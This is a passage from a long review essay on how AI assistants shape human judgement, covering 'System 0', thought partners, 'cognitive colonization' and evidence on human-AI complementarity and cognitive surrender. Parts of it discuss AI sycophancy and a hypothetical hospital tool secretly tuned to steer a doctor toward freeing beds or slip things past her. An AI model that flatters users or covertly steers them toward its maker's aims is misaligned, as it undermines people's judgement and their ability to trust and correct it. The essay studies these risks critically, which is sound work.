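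Julian Jara-Ettinger, who studies psychology and computer science at Yale, suggests his own removal test. Without System 2, people would have a fundamentally different kind of mind, but he doubts that people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do. Riva (2025) proposes a similar experiment in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, which would let people get used to AI that sorts their information, then withdraw it and see what they can no longer do. The results would be useful, but the experiment, like any removal test, would measure only dependence. Even Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), who build on System 0 in *Position*, say that the idea still lacks direct empirical validation.

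### Comfort and growth

Riva worries mainly that System 0 is too pleasant. Companies want people to keep using their products, so they design AI to be easy, predictable and agreeable. But learning requires effort, surprise and disagreement, which this design removes. People therefore grow less the more comfortable the product keeps them, which Riva and his colleagues call the comfort-growth paradox.

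The argument draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learning happens in a "zone of proximal development". *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025) describes this zone as the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Easier tasks teach little, and harder ones confuse the learner. If AI support never stops, the zone may shrink because the learner no longer meets anything that feels difficult.

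Vygotsky's theory supports giving help as well as limiting it, because his zone of proximal development covers what a learner can do only with help. A trainee who can't yet read a brain scan should get assistance, which becomes a problem only if it never tapers off. An assistant that asks what the trainee sees, offers a hint and gradually says less gives the kind of help Vygotsky had in mind. The trainee learns less from one that gives the diagnosis every time, though it is comfortable to use.

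Not all friction is worth keeping. The doctor gains nothing as a moral thinker from hunting for a potassium level in four hundred pages of notes, but she may gain a lot from a difficult half-hour with the daughter. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) distinguishes friction that only makes a product harder to use from "desirable difficulties" that prompt people to analyse. It proposes having several AI agents present structured disagreement instead of a single agreed answer.

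Chiriatti and colleagues' 2025 article offers seven remedies, including deliberate disagreement to counter sycophancy (the tendency of AI to tell users what they want to hear) and support that gradually increases users' autonomy. These are sensible, but they would require companies to make their products less agreeable. It is also unclear how far the diagnosis applies outside consumer apps. A hospital buying software probably cares less about how long doctors spend on it than about costs, errors and empty beds. Those aims could also distort the morning list, though not by making the doctor comfortable.

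### What a thought partner must be able to do

Unlike a layer beneath thought, a partner is something a person knows they are dealing with. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to be "thought partners" that meet three requirements: "you understand me", "I understand you" and "we understand the world".

To understand the doctor, the assistant would need a model of her goals, plans, limits and beliefs, including beliefs that may be false. If she asks for "the scan" when there are two, the assistant should infer that she doesn't know about the later one and tell her. If she has nine minutes before the family arrives, it should start with that scan and leave the medication history for later.

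The doctor must also be able to understand the assistant, so it has to behave in ways she can follow and explain itself in terms she uses. They need a shared and accurate picture of the patient as well. If the assistant uses "poor outlook" to mean death within a month and the doctor takes it to mean life in a nursing home, they can agree on every sentence of a draft while predicting different outcomes.

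Collins and colleagues doubt that these abilities emerge reliably from training larger models on more text. They would give the system explicit models of the user and the world, which it revises with new evidence, as in Bayesian statistics. The system starts with a guess about what the doctor believes, compares her questions with what someone holding that belief would probably ask, and adjusts the guess. It can also use this method to choose its words according to how she is likely to interpret them.

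They saw medicine as a promising field because doctors rarely have enough time for each patient, but in 2024 it wasn't clear to them that the available models met any of the three requirements. Models have improved greatly since then. Still, a high score on a medical exam is mainly evidence of how well a model understands the world. We can learn little from it about whether the model and a particular doctor understand each other.

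The list of requirements has a gap, because a partner can understand my goals without sharing them, as a good salesman understands his customers' goals. Collins and colleagues assume a cooperative partner, and they note that the best human collaborators bring new ideas while sharing our values. But the ability they ask for first, a detailed model of the user's beliefs and limits, is much the same ability that lets System 0 anticipate and steer people. The doctor's assistant knows she has nine minutes, and it could use that knowledge to show her the most important scan or to slip something past her.

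### The cognitive colonizer

Ganapini and colleagues have a name for the bad version. AI acts as a "cognitive colonizer" when it brings "externally designed optimization objectives into the architecture of the self". They contrast this with relying on an outside adviser, and also with living in a skewed information environment (which others have called a "Thinkframe"). A colonized person, on their account, has nobody to refuse, because the foreign aims work from inside and feel native. Colonization requires four conditions:

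1. Outside direction: someone other than the user sets the criteria that steer the system.
2. Incorporation: the user comes to rely on the system and takes up the resulting judgements as their own, even when the system is absent.
3. Opacity: the user can't see the steering when using the system.
4. Misalignment: the user would reject the results on reflection.

Almost any commercial AI meets the condition of outside direction to some extent, since its maker chooses the training data and objectives. The other conditions depend on the product and how people use it. Memory, personalisation and constant background use make incorporation more likely. Secret objectives produce opacity. Misalignment requires a conflict of interest, and advertising is the most obvious source of one. Riva told Communications of the ACM that AI companies, which have large bills to pay, may take money to push users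 towards particular choices without telling them.

The morning list could meet all four conditions without any advertisements. Its maker might sell it to hospitals as a way to shorten stays, and tune it to prioritize cases where an early decision would free a bed. The 71-year-old man would then appear at the top every morning, always with "poor outlook" under his name. After a year, the doctor might have started to think of long-stay stroke patients as overdue decisions, even on her shifts at another hospital that doesn't use the software. Nobody would have told her about the tuning, and she would be appalled to learn of it.

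Whether this counts as colonization depends on the details. If the hospital had announced the bed-saving rule and she had agreed with it, the list would be an ordinary policy, good or bad. If she knew about the tuning and disliked it, she could read the other charts first. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week to correct spelling is hardly colonized. The description fits some possible arrangements, but how many real ones it fits is an open question. Ganapini and colleagues call colonization a theoretical construct, not a cleanly isolated empirical kind.

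Their evidence that AI becomes incorporated in this way is weaker than they suggest. They cite a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI system and went on reproducing its bias after the help stopped. This is worrying, but a biased textbook could presumably have the same effect, and nobody thinks the textbook becomes part of the reader's mind. They also cite a finding by Draxler and colleagues that people who had AI write a text declared themselves its authors although they did not feel that they owned it. That sounds more like taking credit for work they knew wasn't theirs than mistaking the machine's thoughts for their own.

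Ganapini and colleagues also address the puzzle of how AI can threaten us if, as the theory holds, it is part of us. They point out that System 1 threatens us all the time. Someone's implicit biases are part of their own mind, but they may still reject those biases on reflection. Ganapini and colleagues add that System 1 is "native" because the biological brain carries it out, whereas AI joins a mind that is already there. They compare AI to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by a different route.

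The comparison with System 1 answers the puzzle, but the idea of nativeness creates a new problem. The bias that remains after the AI has gone is in the participant's brain, so by this test it is native. A naturalised citizen isn't a colonizer, because a colonizer is someone who serves a foreign power, wherever they were born. Outside direction, secrecy and conflict with the user's own aims make the morning list sinister, and they would make it just as sinister if it were never part of the doctor's mind.

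### A part of my mind is not my partner

Writers on AI often treat partnership and extension as the same thing. In the abstract of their 2025 article, Chiriatti and colleagues call AI systems both "active cognitive partners" and a "genuine cognitive extension". Oktar (2025) writes in *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* that thought partners enable "collaboration and extended cognition". Riva places System 0 outside the individual mind in one paper but, in another with co-authors, treats it as constitutive of the mind.

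But a partner is someone else. I can ask a partner for a second opinion, disagree with them and blame them, which I can do with my own memory only figuratively. Ganapini and colleagues make a similar point in criticising Shaw and Nave. They argue that people don't surrender to themselves, so an AI to which people surrender can't be a system of their own minds. By the same reasoning, an AI with which people collaborate can't be one either, because people don't collaborate with themselves.

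How we describe the AI's role affects what "the human decides" means. Suppose a hospital requires that a human, not an AI, decide when to stop treatment. If the AI is a separate agent, this rule forbids the hospital to act on the AI's verdict alone. If the AI is part of the doctor's mind, the rule permits whatever the AI contributes, so the hospital would still be complying however much the AI's influence grew.

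This difficulty appears in the publicity for System 0. SciTechDaily reported that "the final control must always remain in human hands". In Università Cattolica's *The case for human AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Riva says that System 0 produces content "over which we have no control". The two statements are consistent if control means control of the last step, but then the doctor would be in control even if the software had selected everything she knew about the patient.

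Treating the assistant as a separate agent draws attention back to its aims and its maker's interests. Hospitals expect a visiting specialist to disclose payments from a drug company, and they could also expect the software's maker to disclose what it tuned the list to achieve. Participants in a workshop described in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) worried that dependence on System 0 leaves people open to manipulation through developers' design choices. That concern is much easier to state and act on if we distinguish the developer from the user.

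Treating an AI assistant as part of the user's mind could strengthen the user's claims against its maker, since tampering with someone's mind sounds worse than updating an app. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, connect the extended mind thesis with mental privacy, manipulation and agency. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, report that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. They object that institutions treated the users' distress as a symptom of unhealthy dependence instead of as testimony about what they were losing. If the model had become part of some users' minds, as the thesis may imply, then the company was able to remove that part, which is a good reason to keep scrutinizing the company.

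Gutoreva and colleagues go furthest towards treating AI as part of the person. They argue that we should make AI safe by designing the human and the AI as one system whose members regulate each other, rather than by constraining the AI from outside. Yet they assign goal-setting, moral judgement and value-sensitive decisions to the human, which requires a fairly firm line between the two, and their term "reciprocal constraint" also implies two parties.

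One measure they suggest for this coupling is the mutual information between human and AI decisions, which is how much you can learn about one series of decisions from the other. The measure is symmetrical, so it can't show whether the doctor is copying the assistant or the reverse. It could also be high if the two never communicated but were both good at reading scans. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. This is more useful for finding out whether the doctor still thinks for herself, although she might depart from good suggestions out of stubbornness.

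A prosthetic limb that learns seems to be both a part of its user and a partner. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) treats such a device as a goal-seeking agent that helps its user, who is also an agent, while becoming closely integrated with them. But the device and its user are then two agents in one system. The assistant and the doctor may be as well, and hospital rules can still give them different powers.

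### How much a sliding scale helps

Ganapini and colleagues say that System 0's integration with human thought comes in degrees and varies by task. Gutoreva and colleagues concede that deep integration may occur only with sustained use, on certain tasks or in certain people. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place generative AI between a tool and a social partner, closer to the partner. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that handing over routine computation frees people to think, but handing over evaluation may weaken the abilities that made the help worthwhile.

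This reply removes the need to classify all "AI" the same way. The assistant's recall of the doctor's dictated notes might be close to memory, its draft is more like a colleague's advice, and the morning list is closest to System 0. A hospital could sensibly have different rules for each.

But the decision about the ventilator draws on all of them at once. The list made the case seem overdue, the notes supplied the daughter's remark, and the draft recommended stopping. We can know how integrated each one is without knowing how much of the resulting judgement was the doctor's. A scale also doesn't remove the trade-off between integration and checking. Nor does the degree of integration determine whose aims a system serves, since a tool at either end of the scale can serve the bed manager or the patient.

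Writing down her own view before opening the draft protects the doctor fairly well from the influence of an AI partner. It helps much less when the AI is a layer beneath her thought, because she read the morning list at seven and the view she writes down at nine already reflects it. For an independent view, she would need a colleague who had read the man's record without seeing the list.

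## Whether a person and an AI decide better together

A hospital that buys an AI assistant will care whether a doctor makes better decisions with it, though it may not care whether the assistant counts as a partner, a layer or a part of the doctor's mind. But a doctor can improve with the assistant and still do worse than the assistant alone. A more demanding standard is complementarity, which requires the pair to do better than either the human or the AI alone.

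Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They converted 370 results from these experiments into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. This makes results comparable across tasks as different as guessing house prices and reading X-rays.

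On average, human-AI pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better member of the pair working alone, by 0.23. If doctors alone averaged 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would score 76.4 and the better member alone 78.7. The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing this benefit were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the 0.23 shortfall.

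About 97.7% of the variation in the results on complementarity reflects something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 does not reliably predict how a particular pair will perform. Much depends on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

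The kind of task also matters. When choosing between fixed options, pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or picture (0.19), but this rests on only 34 results and could be chance. The intensive-care doctor's work involves both kinds of task, because producing the draft is creating and signing it is deciding, so neither result alone covers her case.

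### When checking makes things worse

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a human made the final decision after getting the AI's input, as the doctor does. A competent person in this role could make worse decisions than a good AI would make alone, which may seem odd.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions about patients and gets 900 right. The doctor reviews them all. She wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers, which leaves 855. She catches half of the 100 errors and repairs 80% of those, which adds 40. The pair gets 895 right, or 89.5%, slightly worse than the assistant alone. If she wrongly overrides only 2% of the correct answers, that leaves 882, and the pair gets 922 right, or 92.2%.

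She is equally good at catching errors in both versions. She breaks even when she spoils exactly as many answers as she repairs, and 40 out of 900 is about 4.4%. More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the human catches a share *c* of its errors and repairs a share *r* of those, the break-even rate of wrongful overrides is

*c* × *r* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

To stay below this rate, the doctor needs calibrated reliance, which means following the AI when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. She doesn't need to be better than the AI overall. A doctor who would get only 70% right alone could still raise the accuracy of the final answers to 92.2% if she knew which of the assistant's answers to leave unchanged.

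Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are usually also better at knowing how good they are at it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so people must have changed at least four of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones in every hundred reviews. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred pictures. These results fit the hypothesis, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not test it.

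### Doctors, radiologists and consultants

The best-known medical example is a randomised trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the physicians had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Physicians who didn't know which group had written the answers gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

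Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against reading this result as proof that the help was worthless. Its effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. The trial also did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The 92% also deserves some caution, because it comes from only three runs, the researchers had refined the prompt beforehand, and clinicians had already summarized each patient's case. The marking scheme also rewards listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which probably suits a language model.

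In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history improved it by 4%.

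Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI predicted with confidence that nothing was wrong, but got worse when its prediction was uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent when they were not.

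It is easy to treat two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. A radiologist might start from even odds, see a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 60%. The AI also gives 60%. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, she would be right to raise hers to almost 70%. But if both come from the same shadow, raising her estimate would count the shadow twice. The intensive-care doctor could make the same mistake if her own pessimism and the assistant's one-in-twenty estimate both rest on the scan from the first week.

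Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well someone could do by correctly combining the radiologists' judgments with the AI's predictions. They measured this by AUC, the chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination 0.88, so the radiologists did have something to add. But real radiologists did not combine the two correctly. The researchers therefore conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually send a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

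Whether AI improves consultants' work depends on the task. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared management consultants who had access to GPT-4 with consultants who had no AI. Within the AI's range, those with access completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, as Margondai and colleagues report. On a task that the researchers had chosen to lie just outside that range, the consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. MIT Sloan adds that the boundary was not obvious even to highly skilled workers. Because the comparison was with consultants who had no AI, we can't tell whether, on tasks within the AI's range, consultants with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 would have done alone.

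People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The sample is small, and Margondai and colleagues note that the researchers now treat the result as historical. Still, it suggests that introspection may not reveal a person's rate of wrongful overrides, since the doctor could feel that the assistant was improving her decisions whether her rate was 2% or 5%.

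### How old this evidence is

All of these experiments tested AI that is now well out of date, though their publication dates can make it seem more recent. The consultant study appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, three years after OpenAI released GPT-4. The latest version of the radiology paper is from August 2026, but its AI comes from a 2019 article.

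METR's "time horizon" gives some idea of how much AI systems have improved. It measures the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The time horizon therefore grew more than 250-fold in about three years.

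The tasks used to measure this time horizon are mostly in software and research engineering, so it does not measure medical skill. A 50% success rate would also be unacceptable in intensive care, and Margondai and colleagues report the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter as long. Even so, it would be strange to treat a tie between doctors with and without GPT-4 as a fact about doctors and AI in general.

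More recent trials suggest that better working methods can recover much of what the physicians in the diagnosis trial lost. In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 clinicians on similar cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. It gave its own diagnosis, pointed out where this agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised both. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's first.

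The pairs did clearly better than clinicians working alone, but they did not show complementarity. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. The pairs' score did not differ significantly from the AI's, so the safest reading is that clinicians using the AI nearly matched it.

The intensive-care doctor might protect her independence by writing down her view before she opens the assistant's draft. In the trial, clinicians who worked in this order scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, a gap that could be chance. But those who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis followed what the clinician had typed, despite instructions to ignore it until later. If the doctor wants two independent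 opinions, she therefore needs to withhold her notes from the assistant as well as write down her view before reading its draft.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) reports a trial with a simpler set-up and a clearer benefit than the diagnosis trial. In it, 92 physicians decided what to do for the patients in five cases, again with or without GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. The two trials' results might differ because of the tasks, the scoring or the way people used the AI, so we don't yet have good reason to think that AI generally helps more with treatment than with diagnosis.

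### Whether people could learn to do better

A newer objection to the pessimistic average is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right.

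Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned how each case had turned out. Pairs did slightly better than their better member in conditions with this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no difference on average, perhaps because explanations help people who can check them against results and mislead people who can't.

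These studies did not assign feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The argument is still plausible, because the amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament had spent a long time learning where each of their programs went wrong.

But the decision about the ventilator is close to the worst case for learning. If the doctor accepts the one-in-twenty estimate and withdraws ventilation, the man will probably die, and his death will seem to confirm the estimate. She will never find out whether he was the one in twenty. She learns something only when she or the family overrides a pessimistic estimate, and even then only months later, if anyone tells her where the patient went after leaving the unit.

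### Whether the human contribution shrinks

The break-even rate falls quickly as AI gets better. Suppose that the doctor always catches half of the assistant's errors and repairs 80% of those:

| AI alone is right in | Most she can add | Break-even rate of wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 12 points | 17.1% |
| 90% of cases | 4 points | 4.4% |
| 99% of cases | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

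With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, she can change at most about one in 250 of its correct answers before she makes the results worse overall. The table probably overstates how well she would do, because the errors that remain in a better system are likely to be harder to spot, as Edwards found in correspondence chess. By this arithmetic, as assistants improve, a person who only checks answers will end up adding almost nothing or making the results worse.

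The most obvious of several answers to this problem is that some errors are worse than others. The table counts all errors equally, but stopping treatment for a man who would have gone home is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If each error the doctor repairs is ten times as bad as each one she introduces, her break-even rate with the 90% assistant rises from 4.4% to 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about keeping people involved where they can prevent rare but very serious errors. The difference in gravity helps only if the doctor is good at catching grave errors in particular, which would have to be shown.

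She may also know things that the assistant doesn't. The radiologists benefited from the clinical history, which their AI had never seen, but a hospital can remove that advantage by giving the AI the history. The intensive-care assistant already has all four hundred pages. It lacks whatever nobody has written down, such as how the daughter hesitated before she repeated her father's remark about nursing homes.

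Dividing the work between the human and the AI might also do better than having the human check the AI's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments whose designers assigned the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. If the assistant had proved reliable enough, the doctor could leave the prognosis to it and spend her time with the family instead of correcting its estimates.

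Dividing work between a person and an AI adds time for explaining and checking. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, write that we don't yet know how productive human-AI collaborations in science are compared with fully autonomous AI. They express the time a joint project takes as human time plus machine time plus interaction time, and ask when the total is less than either would need alone. This can happen only if each does part of the job and dividing the work saves more time than explaining and checking add.

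### Questions without an answer key

Every score so far depends on someone knowing the right answers, or at least on people agreeing on them. A hotel review is either fake or genuine. With chest X-rays, it is harder to say who is right, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced specialists to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted it as present if their average was above one half. They explain that by "accuracy" they mean agreement with this standard, not with the unobserved truth.

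Researchers could apply the same method to the ventilator decision by asking five ethicists whether to withdraw treatment, then marking the doctor, the assistant and the pair against the majority. The management trial partly did this, since its marking schemes came from a procedure for bringing experts to agreement. But a panel of radiologists substitutes for a fact about the patient's chest, which surgery or an autopsy could sometimes reveal. If the ethicists split three to two, there is no similar way to check which side was right. They may not even be judging the same thing, since one might care most about the man's earlier wishes and another about the life he could still have.

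There may still be a right answer, as philosophers who believe in moral truths hold, but an experimenter needs a way to identify it without assuming that either the doctor or the assistant is wrong. Without one, we can't begin the override calculation. We don't know how often the assistant's moral verdicts are right, and we can't count the doctor's wrongful overrides, because she and the assistant disagree about which ones are wrongful. We also can't tell which of them is the stronger member, so we don't know whether to expect the gain of 0.46 or the loss of 0.54.

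Some parts of the doctor's decision have right answers, such as whether the man could live independently again and whether his daughter has reported his words accurately. Even what he would have wanted can be tested indirectly, because researchers could ask people about their wishes in advance and see whether doctors, an AI, or doctors working with an AI predict them best. The experiments on complementarity are relevant to all these questions, and they give the doctor good reason to be cautious about overriding a well-tested prognosis.

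But even with a perfect prediction of the man's wishes, she would still have to decide how much weight to give a remark he made years ago, and whether his son's hope should count at all. GPT-4's 92% and the 90% on pictures of birds are not evidence about whether an AI, or a doctor with an AI, should settle those questions.

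## How an AI answer changes judgement in the moment

Studies of human-AI pairs usually compare final scores, so we learn little from them about how seeing an AI's answer changes a person's thinking. The intensive-care doctor might read the one-in-twenty estimate and check the latest scan, or she might stop thinking about the question. Psychologists have begun to study these reactions by secretly controlling whether the AI is right.

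### A third system

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose Tri-System Theory. Intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2) take place in the brain. AI is System 3, which they define as external, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning it responds to its users and surroundings.

Most of the theory is a list of routes from a question to an answer. In deliberation, the person has an intuitive response, notices a conflict or a doubt, and switches to System 2 reasoning. In cognitive offloading, the person gives part of the work to the AI but keeps reasoning and fits the result into their own view. In cognitive surrender, the person thinks about the question briefly, if at all, then consults the AI and adopts its answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave also describe mixed routes, such as overruling the AI and then inventing a reason. When the assistant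 gives the doctor a prognosis of one in twenty, she is offloading if she weighs it against the scan and surrendering if she adopts it as her own opinion as soon as she reads it.

Surrender closely resembles the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers required of an extended mind. By this definition, Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in their example who uses a notebook as his memory, surrenders to it every day.

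Ganapini and colleagues doubt that AI counts as a separate cognitive system, but the experiments don't depend on whether it does. The experiments test whether people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's, and anyone who thinks that people defer to advisers would also predict that it does.

### Puzzles with planted answers

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at individual puzzles.

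In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation. People could consult it as often as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

In Shaw and Nave's study, people with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave report a 25-point rise and a 15-point fall, although the fall is closer to 14.

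These percentages understate the effect of consulting the chatbot, because they include the many puzzles on which people could have consulted it but didn't. In the second experiment, people who hardly ever used the chatbot did about as well as people without one. If the same was true of the unconsulted puzzles in the first experiment, accuracy on the consulted ones must have risen by about 46 points, to 92%, when the chatbot was right and fallen by about 27 points, to 19%, when it was wrong. On that assumption, people who consulted the chatbot were right nearly as often as it was.

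Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the others.

It is harder to tell how much of this was surrender, because a typed answer doesn't show how much scrutiny came before it. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%. But the planted error was the answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so many of those who followed the chatbot would presumably have made the same mistake without it. Others may have checked its explanation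 and found it convincing. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on surrender in these cases. The comparison with people working alone is better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71% right when it was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot more than made up for the lack of time, which is why a doctor with nine minutes before a family meeting would want one. But when the chatbot was wrong, accuracy under time pressure fell below the 33% that people scored without it.

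### When surrender pays

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. We can use their results to estimate how good the system has to be. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, access to it changes average accuracy by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points

This is positive when *p* is greater than 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. With unrounded results, the threshold is 36%. Counting only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot changes the threshold little, because the gain and the loss grow by nearly the same factor.

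Even with access to a chatbot that was right only about half the time, people averaged about 51% overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people used a chatbot that was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would average about 67%. Copying it every time would get them 90%, so most of the shortfall would come from not consulting it enough. At least for puzzles, people with a very good AI may lose more accuracy by working independently than by accepting its answers uncritically.

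If the AI does ten times as much harm when it turns a right answer wrong as it does good when it turns a wrong answer right, it has to be right more than 86% of the time. A doctor deciding whether to withdraw ventilation should use something like that threshold.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do without AI. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The last column of this table shows the result of the same calculation for each group.

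| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

In the third experiment, each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so the break-even points are rough. Still, the people with rewards and feedback had less to gain from a correct chatbot and more to lose from a wrong one. When they could use the chatbot, they got 63% of the puzzles right overall, which was no better than without it.

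Whether it is rational to defer also depends on what a person has reason to believe. Shaw and Nave add that people who surrender may not know when or why they have done so, and their participants didn't know how often the chatbot was wrong. A doctor who has merely stopped checking the assistant's prognoses may get the same results for years as a colleague who tested them on past patients and decided to rely on them, but only the colleague has a policy she can revise when the software changes.

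### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but in medicine it is often sensible to delay an answer. The doctor could say that she doesn't know whether the man will recover and wait a week for another scan. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know.

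In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and pre-recorded wrong answers. That replication, Study 1b, produced the largest drop in declined questions, from 44% to 3%.

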